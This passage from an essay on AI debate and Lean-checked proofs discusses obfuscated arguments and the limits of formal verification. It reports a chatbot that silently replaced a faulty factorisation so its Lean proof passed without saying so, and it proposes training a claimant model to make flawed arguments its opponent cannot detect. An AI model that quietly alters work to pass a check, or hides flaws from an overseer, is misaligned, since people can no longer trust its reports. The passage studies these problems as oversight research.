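This also stops the claimant from relying on subclaims that nobody can settle. He can't prove in Lean that RSA-2048 is prime, because at least one of his subclaims is false however he divides up the intervals. A false statement has no proof in Lean as long as Lean's logic is consistent and its kernel has no bugs. His opponent can prove that the number isn't prime by formalising the theory behind the Miller–Rabin test and having the computer do the arithmetic.

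Requiring a proof in Lean involves much the same trade-off as requiring the claimant to write out every step, except that Lean's kernel does the opponent's search. A failed check shows only that the claimant hasn't justified a step, which may still be true. Lean also lets the claimant mark a gap with the word "sorry", so the opponent knows exactly which steps still need an argument.

Machine-checked proofs used to take people so long to write that few bothered. Georges Gonthier completed one for the four-colour theorem in 2005, almost three decades after Appel and Haken's proof. AI systems are making the work faster. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Mint, the model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 on formalising and verifying it. If formalising an argument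 takes only a fifth as long as finding it, a judge can reasonably expect the claimant to do it.

### What the check leaves open

A machine check confirms that a formal statement follows, but someone still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. "Every even prime number above 2 is a perfect square" has a valid proof, because there are no even primes above 2. In a long formal development, a similar mistake could be hidden in a definition.

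A dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, illustrates the problem. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The committee later released Lean code. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, the code proves a weak form of existence that the official prize description expressly rules out as a solution. If this critic is right, the announcement would be misleading even if every step of the proof were correct.

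At least this objection is easy to state. The critic compared what the proof establishes with what the problem asks for, and didn't need to find a bad step in 1,147 pages. Statements are usually far shorter than their proofs, so a judge who only has to check the statement has much less to read.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and its proof passed the check. The check confirmed the theorem but did not test the argument they had supplied.

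Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and uses a different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who borrows an intermediate result from the paper, because the Lean proof may never have established that result. The procedure makes such mismatches more likely, since a system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can succeed by replacing a bad step with a good one.

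Most disputes also contain claims that no formal proof can settle. Lean could confirm that the treasurer's 3,000 entries add up to a £40 surplus, but not that entry 1,742 matches its receipt. Formalising his argument would turn each entry into an assumption, and Lean would check only that the conclusion follows from those assumptions, so the bad entry would be as hard to find as before. A claimant could likewise hide a flaw among the premises of a formalised argument about caffeine and exam results, or about which heuristics work in physics.

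### An experiment that could settle the question

Machine-checked mathematics does give researchers something that the earlier debate experiments lacked, which is a way to find the flaw after the debate is over. Guan and Hou recommend testing debate on deep trees with hidden flaws and unequal costs of checking, once training is stable enough. A decisive version, which goes beyond their proposal, could work like this:

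1. Researchers take 300 theorems and alter each one so that it is false, with a Lean proof that it is false. They tell both debaters this but withhold the proof, because a counterexample might let the opponent test each step against it.
2. The claimant writes an argument for the false statement in ordinary mathematical prose, with 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. Training rewards him when opponents fail to find a flaw.
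3. The opponent, a copy of the same model, names the step she thinks is wrong. She does this with as much computing power as the claimant used, then with ten times and a hundred times as much.
4. The researchers formalise the steps one by one, spending whatever it takes, to find out which are false. People check these translations, so that the translator doesn't quietly repair a bad step.

If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, an opponent who guesses will name the flawed step 0.1% of the time, or about once in every three or four sets of 300 arguments. If she gets 30 of 300 right, her success rate is 10%, and 29 independent attempts at an argument would give her a 95% chance of finding its flaw. If she gets none right, her true rate is probably below 1%.

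A low rate of finding flaws wouldn't be enough to show that the arguments are obfuscated. A fresh copy of the claimant should search for the flaw too, because if it succeeds, the claimant has told an ordinary lie that the opponent missed. The researchers should also test how much better the opponent does with more computing power. If ten times as much lets her find most flaws, refuting the arguments takes a lot of computing power, but a developer could pay for it. If even a hundred times as much leaves her close to guessing, the arguments are obfuscated in the full sense.

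The set also needs correct arguments for true theorems, which the opponent receives with the same warning that the conclusion is false. If she claims just as confidently that steps in these are wrong, the judge can't use her confidence to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Barnes regards this part of the problem as unsolved.

A second set of disputes should use claims that nobody can formalise. Researchers could write financial accounts for an imaginary club, include one false entry, and count how many receipts the opponent checks before she finds it. They could also give the physics arguments from 2020 to physicists who have never seen them, and pay them to search for flaws for several weeks. They should repeat all the experiments with weaker and stronger models. The problem should shrink as AI systems improve if stronger opponents find a growing share of the flaws that equally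 strong claimants produce, and it will get worse if that share falls.
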